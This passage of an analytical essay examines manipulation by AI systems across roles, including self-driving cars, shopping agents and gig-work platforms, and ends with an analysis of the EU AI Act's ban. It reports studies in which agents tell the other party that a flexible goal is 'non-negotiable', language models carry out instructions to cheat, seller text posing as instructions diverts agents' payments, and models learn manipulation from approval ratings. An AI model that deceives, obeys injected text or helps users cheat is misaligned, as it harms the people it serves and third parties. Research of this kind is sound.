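Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, found that Waymos behaved cooperatively in lane changes more often than human drivers. But they warn against drawing firm conclusions from the dataset because it contains inaccuracies. They also cite a field experiment in which people drove differently behind an automated car only if they could see that it was automated. Waymos are easy to recognise, so people may drive differently around them too.

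A car that always gives way can get stuck, which gives its operator a reason to make it pushier. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), a senior product manager said Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. A pedestrian said he was caught off guard when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

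This doesn't establish that Waymo uses a planner like Sadigh's, or that its cars choose manoeuvres for their effect on people. It does show that a fleet, unlike human drivers, can change its behaviour all at once. People in San Francisco had years to learn that Waymos wait, and a software update can make that knowledge out of date.

### Is edging in manipulation?

The woman who brakes has seen a car moving into her lane and concluded, correctly, that she should slow down. The car created her reason for braking rather than pointing out an existing one, so this isn't rational persuasion. It looks more like coercion, because the car has removed the option of carrying on safely at the same speed. But "coercion" is a strong word for a second's delay, and human drivers merge this way every day. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that having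 to stop at a red light hardly counts as a violation of autonomy.

Susser and colleagues' definition excludes ordinary edging in, because the influence is visible and wanting to avoid a crash is not a weakness. Noggle's account also excludes it, because the woman is not making a mistake when she brakes. Sunstein's test gives a less certain answer. Braking involves little reflection, but a driver with only a second to react has no time for more, so the car may have engaged her judgement as much as the situation allows.

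By contrast, edging in is manipulative under Klenk's definition, because the planner selects whatever movement produces the best response, regardless of whether it shows her a reason. This holds even though edging in does show her one. By the same standard, a human driver who edges into a queue without caring what anyone thinks is a manipulator, which supports the complaint that the definition is too broad.

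The planner meets the behavioural tests for intent unusually clearly, because its program explicitly predicts how the human will respond. If the woman would have reacted differently, the car would have chosen differently. An everyday merge is therefore one of the clearest examples of intent in this sense, which shows that such intent is not enough for manipulation.

Backing up at an intersection is easier to classify as signalling, because it accurately shows the other driver that the car is letting her go first, although Sadigh and colleagues never programmed the car to communicate. Tailgating is harder to excuse because it works partly by making the driver in front anxious. It could count as manipulation under Noggle's account if the anxiety is out of proportion to the danger, and as a threat if it isn't.

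The unpredictable drone is the strongest candidate for manipulation. Its reward always penalised collisions, but it gained by making people doubt that it would avoid them. Someone who gave way because she overestimated the risk of being hit acted on a false belief that the drone had encouraged, and she couldn't easily have discovered that its changes in behaviour had a purpose. A car that used the same method on a public road would meet both Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation and Noggle's.

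### Displays that tell pedestrians what a car will do

Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a wave or a glance, which a car without a driver can't give. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) noticed that the cars also leave out courtesies between drivers, such as flashing the headlights in thanks. Designers have proposed exterior lights and screens to replace these signals, and some are already in use. Waymo's cars, for instance, can show on a roof display that they are yielding to a pedestrian.

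Displays on the outside of automated cars can give pedestrians false information. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Kai Holländer, Philipp Wintersberger and Andreas Butz had 18 people cross a road in virtual reality in front of cars with such displays. For one group, the displays were sometimes wrong. Participants had high trust in the displays from the start. The errors sharply reduced their trust and their sense of safety, but both soon recovered, as did their willingness to cross.

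Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues reported similar misuse in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020). After a series of accurate signals, the display indicated that a simulated car would yield when it did not, and some people stepped into the road. Both experiments were simulations, so people had less reason to check than they would beside real traffic. But the results resemble those of the fire experiment with the guide robot, in which people also followed a machine they had seen fail.

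A car's external display can mislead pedestrians even when it works perfectly. A car might show "Safe to cross" because it is stopping, while a van overtaking it in the next lane is not. A message that describes only what the car is doing, such as "stopping", leaves pedestrians to judge whether the rest of the road is safe.

### Drivers who have to supervise

A Level 2 system requires constant attention but gives the driver almost nothing to do. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 people on a test track supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many of them had expected the car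 to avoid the object.

This matters to regulators and manufacturers who rely on cameras to check where drivers are looking. A camera can detect a driver reading messages, but not one who watches the road and assumes she won't need to act. Drivers also adapt to the checks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, gave 14 people a Tesla with the Autopilot system for a month. They learned to respond to attention reminders before the warnings escalated, but this didn't reliably make them more attentive.

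At Level 3, drivers are allowed to stop watching the road, so the risk comes when they have to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 80 metres in that time. People holding a phone or tablet took longer, while those who had already practised a takeover were quicker. Even after touching the controls, the driver still has to work out what is happening.

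A product's name can encourage overtrust before anyone has driven the car. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified by name but not by maker. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than about a third for any other name. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety gave one real system two invented names, each with a matching introduction. Afterwards, 42% of people who had heard about "AutonoDrive" overestimated what it could do, compared with 11% for "DriveAssist". The introductions also differed in tone, so the difference can't be attributed to the name alone.

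Experience with a system may influence drivers more than its name does. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, and its advertising emphasised this.

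Dashboard displays can correct overtrust as well as cause it. In a simulator study by Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013), *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow in an automated car. Those who saw an estimate of how well the car could drive itself trusted it less and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, so the display would be dangerous if the estimate were wrong. People can also miss what a display shows. When the IIHS showed people the dashboard of a Mercedes with driver assistance, many couldn't tell when lane-centring had switched off, even after training.

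Overtrust comes closer to manipulation when a company knows that the name of its driver-assistance system misleads people about when they must pay attention, but keeps the name because it sells cars. The driver acts on that false belief months later, while driving, when she has no time to reconsider it.

### Passengers, paid routes and advertising

A robotaxi passenger hands over the choice of route as well as the driving. Researchers have already studied how to use that choice. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a pricing scheme in which a ride service offers several routes at different prices and learns how much delay people will accept for a discount. In related simulations, when automated cars took longer routes for the common good, the average delay was about a quarter of that in the worst case where everyone chose selfishly.

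The discount is offered openly, because passengers see the price and the delay before they decide. The same research group is also developing software that routes automated cars so that human drivers, reacting to the traffic, spread out more efficiently. Those drivers would receive no offer and might never know that anyone had arranged the traffic around them. Still, they would be responding sensibly to real road conditions, so this would not be manipulation under most definitions.

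Paid routing for advertisers is mostly hypothetical. In 2014 Google obtained a US patent on offering customers a free or discounted ride to an advertiser's premises, possibly in a self-driving car. The patent describes comparing the cost of the ride with the likely profit from the customer. A passenger who accepts a free ride to a particular shop knows what she is getting. A robotaxi could also take a slightly longer route past a sponsor's shop without telling the passenger, though this is conjecture. She might not notice, since she sees only the route she travels, but she could compare it with a navigation app on her phone.

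Advertising inside cars, by contrast, already exists. The navigation app Waze shows drivers sponsored places on its map, and Uber has put advertisements on tablets in some of its drivers' cars. In early 2025 Jeep owners complained about full-screen advertisements for extended warranties that appeared when their cars stopped. The manufacturer, Stellantis, said a software fault had prevented some owners from opting out. These advertisements are annoying but easy to recognise.

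More personal targeting is at the patent stage. A Ford application published in 2024 describes choosing advertisements based on the car's destination and what people inside are saying. Ford said that filing patent applications is a normal part of business and doesn't necessarily reveal its plans. In 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased version of Waymo's privacy policy that mentioned using riders' data to personalise advertisements. Waymo said the text was a placeholder and that it had no plans to use data from its in-car cameras for targeted advertising.

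Many cars already have voice assistants, and a human-sounding voice can make people trust a car's driving more. In *The mind in the machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car with a female voice and a name, Iris, while others had a self-driving car with neither. People trusted Iris more, although both cars drove identically, and they blamed it less for a crash that another driver had caused.

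An assistant may also have instructions about what it can say about the driving. In December 2025 TechCrunch reported that Waymo was testing Google's Gemini as an assistant for passengers, after Wong found its instructions in the app's code. Gemini was instructed to keep its identity separate from the driving software and not to comment on specific driving events. This stops the chatbot from inventing reasons for a manoeuvre it didn't control, but it also means the assistant can't tell a passenger why the car has just braked hard.

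## Agents that act for people and software that manages workers

People give instructions to both robotaxis and shopping agents, but a robotaxi passenger hands over the driving for one journey, while a shopper can hand over a year's purchases. In ride-hailing and delivery work, software instructs people instead. An AI that acts for someone can change what happens to her without affecting her thinking at all, whereas software that manages her has to change what she does.

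Shopping agents are still fairly limited. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), the UK Competition and Markets Authority described early ones that search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirms. The authority warned that an agent might not be a "faithful servant" and might steer people towards more profitable products without them noticing.

### A purchase, step by step

Suppose Pauline tells her agent to find "something to help me sleep, not too expensive". The agent has to interpret the request and may ask her questions. If it asks whether she prefers tablets or capsules, she will probably pick one, and other options, such as thicker curtains, will never come up. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering, but only with simulated shoppers.

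Next, the agent searches for sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When the agents searched for themselves, going from three search results to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, so a seller could gain more from replying quickly than from cutting the price.

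Shortlisting brings in other biases. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop on a mock website that showed eight products in random positions. All three favoured the top row, and telling a model to ignore position made little difference. The models also differed in which products they chose, with Claude Sonnet 4 picking one fitness watch 45% of the time and the other two picking it about 25%. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Pauline could therefore start getting a different brand because of an update she never heard about.

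*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an assistant that shows the shopper two products with an agent that picks one, and points out that an accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a good purchase. One reason is that shoppers judge a product partly by what appears next to it. A £15 box of pills seems cheap beside a £40 one, even if the agent describes both correctly.

Finally, the agent may ask for approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) sets out the steps an agent can take, from recommending a product to shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, going to checkout and purchasing it. In the paper's tests, the agent is told that the user wants the purchase completed and wants to be interrupted only when truly necessary. But Pauline's dislike of interruptions doesn't mean she has agreed to a particular supplement. As a safeguard, the paper proposes a second model that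 is given only the shopper's concern and the product information, not the instruction to complete the purchase. If the product information isn't good enough, the agent has to stop and ask.

### Why a summary hides the steering

Suppose the agent finds twenty products, drops the best one early on, and truthfully tells Pauline, "This is the best value of the three I compared." It may have dropped the best product because a rival had paid, because the product was in the bottom row, or because it would take a month to arrive. Pauline can't tell which from the message, and to find out she would have to repeat the search she wanted to avoid.

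An experiment with real goods suggests that people don't notice when their agent does badly. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with each other without asking anyone to approve the deals. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, run only for research, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were large, since the median price was $12.

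Participants later saw the results of all the versions and rated how fair the deals were on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to haggle hard had no significant effect on prices. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the weaker agents were less skilled but still loyal to their users. But if people can't tell when their agent bargains badly, they are also unlikely to notice when it is working for somebody else.

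Supervising an agent only partly protects it from deceptive design. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on websites with 16 types of deceptive design, such as boxes ticked in advance. The agents often failed to recognise the trick, and sometimes recognised it but carried on to finish the task. One agreed to personalised advertising because it took this to be a condition of subscribing. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of the tricks, but it was mentally demanding and narrowed the supervisors' attention.

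A user's presence can also make an agent less honest with the other party. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user called a goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other party that it was "non-negotiable". Agents did this more often when the user took part, though it hardly improved the deals.

### Sellers who target the agent

A seller who knows that software will read a product page can tailor the page to it. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's share of sales in a quarter of the experiments.

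Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest wording, a seller could charge $21.40 more for a $100 pair of headphones and the model would still choose it half the time.

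Some of these sentences, if true, could be good reasons to buy. A product that 10,000 people have chosen may well be better than one that nobody has. Others changed only the presentation. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" earned one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both give the same fact. Patients similarly respond more favorably to a survival rate than to the equivalent fatality rate.

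In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest tactics, including invented awards, scare stories about competitors and text posing as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and some smaller models were more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. Newer models may be harder to fool, but sellers can keep testing new wording on them.

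It isn't obvious who has been manipulated in these cases. If a salesman flatters a secretary into ordering overpriced paper, he has manipulated the secretary, and the employer bears the cost. If software does the ordering, the employer still pays, but the salesman may not have bypassed anyone's reasoning. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, manipulation must exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, but here the weaknesses are in the model.

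One reply is that the agent has become part of how Pauline decides, so interfering with it is like tampering with a cook's scales. This is convincing if she reads the recommendation, believes it and approves the purchase, but not if the agent has standing permission to buy, because then she never thinks about the pills. An invented award would still be fraud, whether a person or an agent read it. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" may be true, and then she has paid too much even though nobody lied.

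### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

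| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report each roll | 95% |
| By giving rules | Say what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Pick an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

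A second study, with 801 people, let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and the dial let them ask for more money without spelling out the lie. Some participants may also have assumed that a setting the researchers offered must be acceptable. Either way, the design of the controls changed what people did without giving them a new reason to cheat. A company could do the same with a tax app that has a slider marked "maximise refund". The user would choose the setting freely, so it would be hard to say that the company had persuaded her of anything.

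How people instruct an agent seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die task they didn't clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the difference was small: people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%.

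Machines, however, followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting in that particular task, added to the user's own message, but a developer can't write one for every possible kind of cheating.

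### How platforms steer working hours

Ride-hailing drivers can usually log off when they like, so a platform that wants more cars on the road has to give drivers a reason to stay or make it harder to stop. Uber's Quest and Lyft's Challenges pay a bonus for completing a set number of trips, and The Rideshare Guy's *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience* describes how an app can select a challenge in advance and send reminders about it. Tech Policy Press reports that Uber has also reminded drivers when they are close to an earnings goal. Uber offers drivers a new fare before the current ride ends, which Tech Policy Press compares to Netflix's autoplay. Drivers get little time to decide on these offers, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

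These methods work differently. Suppose a driver has completed 17 of the 20 trips she needs for a £60 bonus, and an ordinary trip pays £8. Three more trips will earn her £84, or £28 each, so she has a good reason to carry on. Now suppose the app tells her that she is £6 short of £200 for the day. She gets nothing extra for reaching £200, and the next trip still pays £8. If the alert keeps her driving, it does so by exploiting people's tendency to treat a round number as the place to stop, even though she can see the alert on her screen just as she can see the bonus offer.

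Pay rules can also steer drivers who don't know them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their records. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Over the following year, average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 to £19.06. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour.

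Some drivers suspected that they would get fewer offers if they refused jobs. One described thinking, after two refusals, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". The suspicion influenced that driver whether or not Uber had such a rule. Similarly, people gave way to the unpredictable drone because they were unsure what it would do.

The drivers in the audit were volunteers who may have been unhappier than most, and demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, so Binns and colleagues can't say how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing. They also didn't measure how any single prompt affects working hours. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, says that dynamic pay leads people to stay online longer and take worse jobs, and cites a finding that riders and drivers spend an average of ten hours a week waiting unpaid.

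Longer hours don't prove that a platform has manipulated its workers. In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in some American cities at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and showing them how it divided each fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, compared drivers in Los Angeles with those in neighbouring areas that got the change three months later. They estimate that the change increased weekly hours on Lyft by between 8.6% and 33.3%, though some of the extra time may have come from rival apps. Drivers also earned more per hour. They were responding to better terms that they could see.

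### Is it coercion?

*Beyond Riding* (2025) describes platforms' games and rewards as ways to "psychologically trick and coerce" workers, but tricking and coercing are different wrongs. A platform that cuts off drivers for refusing jobs is coercing them rather than tricking them, because a driver who gives in has understood the threat correctly. The earnings alert contains no threat, so if it wrongs the driver, it does so by manipulation.

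Low pay offers are harder to classify. According to a Washington Center for Equitable Growth report cited in Sheera (2026), *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage*, Uber and Lyft track how often drivers work and for what pay, to find those who will accept the least. Suppose a driver whose rent is due gets an offer of £5 for a trip that would pay someone else £8. The offer gives her an extra option compared with having no work, but it pays £3 less than she would have got if the platform hadn't known she was desperate. Whether this is coercion depends on which comparison is fair, which in turn depends on what a platform owes its drivers.

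"Exploitation" may be a better word for this than "manipulation", since needing money is not a flaw in her reasoning. But secrecy makes it easier, because a driver who can't see what others get has no reason to hold out for more.

Unequal power makes recognizing manipulation less useful to a driver who can't afford to log off, though it doesn't turn the manipulation into coercion. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because "we do not have any other option".

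In interviews reported by Knowledge at Wharton, some drivers enjoyed chasing good ratings, while others built their own tools to track their pay and sometimes manipulated the platform's algorithm in return.

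## How the EU ban on manipulative AI fits each role

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain manipulative AI systems whatever their role, so the same rules apply to a feed, a care robot and an app that manages drivers. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques and protects everyone. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

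### The conditions in the text

The ban applies to a system only if the system meets every condition in one column of this table.

| | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group | Materially distorting the behaviour of the vulnerable person or a member of the vulnerable group |
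| Ability to decide | The distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision | No such condition |
| Decision | They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No such condition |
| Harm | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm to them, another person or a group | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm to them or another person |

Both points cover anyone who places such a system on the EU market, supplies it for first use or uses it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the wider wording.

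Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the ban, says that the ban can apply even if a company did not intend to cause significant harm. But regulators may be unable to assume that the company intended to distort behaviour if outside factors that it could not reasonably foresee caused the distortion. The recital names virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over what people perceive. It says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment that meets medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. It also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

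The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets them. The Commission approved a draft on 4 February 2025, and the final version followed in July. The guidelines have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

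### Which techniques count

The standard example of a subliminal technique is an image flashed too briefly to notice. The European Commission also includes speech masked by other sounds and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The Commission says subliminal techniques can influence people who are unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions. Taken literally, this would cover most recommender systems, since few users know how a feed ranks posts, but a court would probably interpret it more narrowly.

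Virtual reality headsets can meet even a narrow test for subliminal techniques, because redirected walking depends on rotations of the virtual scene that the user can't detect. An avatar that copies the user's nods is a harder case, because the user sees every nod and only fails to notice the copying. Some users may also notice a rotation that others can't detect.

Rosenberg's feedback loop, in which a system reads a person's reactions and adjusts its sales pitch, may count as manipulation under the ban even if it isn't subliminal. The Commission's examples of manipulation include advertising software that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

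The recital includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. This puts the law closer to Noggle and Klenk than to Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence. If Pauline's care robot says it is worried about her, the ban could apply even if she recognizes the tactic.

The ban doesn't require anyone to have planned the manipulation either. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them. The models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned manipulation in the second way. "Merely incidental" manipulation isn't banned if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but the guidelines give no way to tell it from learned manipulation. One possible test is whether training rewarded the behaviour.

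Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary errors may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. True statements are harder to classify, and most of what the chatbots said in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was true.

The Commission notes that, under consumer law, accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. It describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives and supportive of people's ability to evaluate what they hear. It is doubtful that making claims faster than anyone could check them meets that standard. A chatbot with secret instructions to argue for one side does not meet it, even if all its claims are true, but the ban applies only if its other conditions are also met.

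The Commission also thinks that telling people they are dealing with an AI reduces the risk of deception. It accepts that some techniques may still work on people who have read the notice, and Gallegos and colleagues' experiment with labels suggests that this may be common.

### Who answers for the system

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company can be both. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, forbid banned uses in their contracts and give deployers proper instructions. Deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass its safeguards.

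How much each party must do depends on what it controls. If a care home sets its robots to plead with residents who refuse their medication, the home is a deployer and shares responsibility with the manufacturer. If a woman chooses the same setting for the robot in her father's home, she is not a deployer, because the use is private. The manufacturer is still responsible for selling a robot that pleads.

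A seller that writes a product page to exploit the habits of shopping agents may be neither a provider nor a deployer, since it neither built the agent nor uses it. If the seller uses AI to write the page, it is a deployer of that AI. But the page manipulates the shopping agent, and the ban protects only people.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, as well as systems built solely for research. The Commission cites studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. Without this exemption, some of the experiments regulators would need as evidence might be illegal.

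### Decisions that people would not otherwise have taken

A system can meet the ban's condition on distorting behaviour if the distortion is either its objective or its effect. The European Commission attributes objectives to systems as well as to companies, so a recommender system that has learned to change its users could meet the condition even if nobody at the platform wanted it to change them. An effect that hasn't happened yet can also count if there is enough evidence that it is likely.

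The distortion must be substantial. Under point (a), it must leave people much less able to make an informed decision. The Commission interprets an informed decision as one made with an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour.

Feeds rarely have so large an effect at any one moment. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, even weeks of exposure to X's algorithm moved opinions only slightly. The Commission's reading of distortion includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, so the ban could in principle cover such shifts. But point (a) also requires a changed decision. Some users did decide to follow political activists they would not otherwise have followed, but it would be hard to show that the algorithm had left them much less able to choose whom to follow.

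People can become dependent on a companion app without making any decision that a regulator could point to. If Pauline gradually stops ringing her sister, she may never have decided to stop. The farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested did change an identifiable decision, but only about whether to stay for another minute or so, which is trivial compared with the harm of dependence.

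The Commission eases this problem by reading the condition to include behaviour as well as decisions. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. Point (b) avoids the problem because it doesn't mention decisions. But the Commission excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities in point (b) because anyone can be lonely. A lonely man of 40 with a good income and no disability can therefore rely only on point (a).

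Cars affect people who never chose to deal with the software, and the ban protects them as much as it protects users. A driver who brakes when a car edges into her lane can still make an informed decision, because she understands the situation. But a pedestrian who steps out because a display wrongly indicates that a car will yield has acted on false information and could be killed. Misleading one person can also harm another, for example when a misled driver hits a cyclist.

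The ban probably does not cover a car's driving software. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as passed in 2024, only a few provisions apply to high-risk safety systems in vehicles, and the ban, in Article 5, is not one of them. Vehicle safety law covers those systems instead. A voice assistant that suggests a paid stop is not a safety system, so the ban can apply to it.

The ban fits delegates worst, because it is worded for cases where a person decides and a system interferes. If Pauline's agent hides a seller's payment from her and she approves the purchase, it may have distorted her decision. If the agent has standing permission to buy, her only decision was to give that permission, perhaps months earlier and with good information. The agent can then spend her money badly every week without distorting her behaviour. An agent that asks for approval less often is therefore less likely to fall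 under the ban, although its user has less protection.

Point (b) might help workers, since the ban is not limited to consumers. The European Commission takes a "specific" economic situation to mean mainly a lasting one, such as extreme poverty, but says that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. A platform that identified the drivers deepest in debt and offered them the lowest pay could be exploiting such a vulnerability. It is less clear whether it would be distorting their behaviour, since a driver who accepts a low offer because her rent is due has a good reason to do so. An alert about a round-number earnings goal looks more like distortion, but one extra trip rarely does significant harm.

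### How much harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. It also considers harm that builds up over time, which matters for feeds and companion apps. But it says the effect on each individual must always be significant, so a small loss does not count even if millions of people suffer it.

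This condition leaves many uses outside the ban. In the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot is allowed to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A companion app is allowed to seem human and keep its users more engaged if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A company is allowed to trick its own employees with fake phishing messages in security training.

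Walter's robot probably stays outside the ban as long as the tablet is good for him and the pleading doesn't seriously distress him. The recital's exception for medical treatment would cover the robot only if the treatment met legal and medical standards, including any required explicit consent from Walter or his legal representative. If the robot keeps coaxing him after he says he feels faint, physical harm becomes much more likely. Point (b) would then fit well, since the robot would be exploiting his dementia. One of the Commission's examples is a robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health.

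### Pauline's sleep supplement

Suppose Pauline lives in the EU and the useless supplement costs €15 a month. The table shows how point (a)'s conditions on technique and decision apply to each way of selling it to her.

| Role | Does it use a banned type of technique? | Does it distort her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Selector: an advertisement appears at two in the morning | Doubtful, because targeted advertising is usually lawful, but it may exploit her tiredness | Perhaps, if she would not have bought the pills in daylight |
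| Adviser: a chatbot recommends the pills and hides the payment | Probably, as deception | Yes, if knowing about the payment would have stopped her |
| Companion: a care robot says that it is worried about her | Probably, even if she sees through it | Yes, if she buys the pills to comfort it |
| Surroundings: an avatar looks a little like her daughter | Probably, if she doesn't notice the resemblance | Possibly, but this would be hard to show |
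| Operator: her car suggests a pharmacy that has paid | Possibly, as deception about why it chose that shop | Only if she would not otherwise have bought the pills or gone there |
| Delegate: her agent adds the pills to the basket | Possibly, if it hides the payment | Only if she approves the basket |
| Manager: software rewards her home helper for sales | Probably not, because the helper understands the reward | The helper may distort it, but the helper is not an AI system |

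None of the seven versions meets the ban's requirement of significant harm. Pauline loses €180 a year, which is annoying but not significant for most people. If 100,000 customers each lose the same amount, the firm takes €18 million a year, but each customer's loss is still €180.

Small changes would bring some versions within the ban. Pauline might spend €300 a month from her savings on the pills. Or she might have sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and put off seeing a doctor because she trusts the pills. If the company responsible could reasonably have foreseen this, the harm would probably be significant. The chatbot and the robot would then be the clearest cases under point (a).

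Pauline's age alone is not enough under point (b), because the system must exploit a vulnerability that she has because of her age. The European Commission says that older people might have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complicated technology, but a sharp 78-year-old who sleeps badly may not have any such vulnerability. The case is stronger if the system picks out older people because they are easier to mislead. In a similar example from the Commission, AI targets older people with offers of expensive medical treatments, and they lose a significant part of their savings.

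### Objections to the wording

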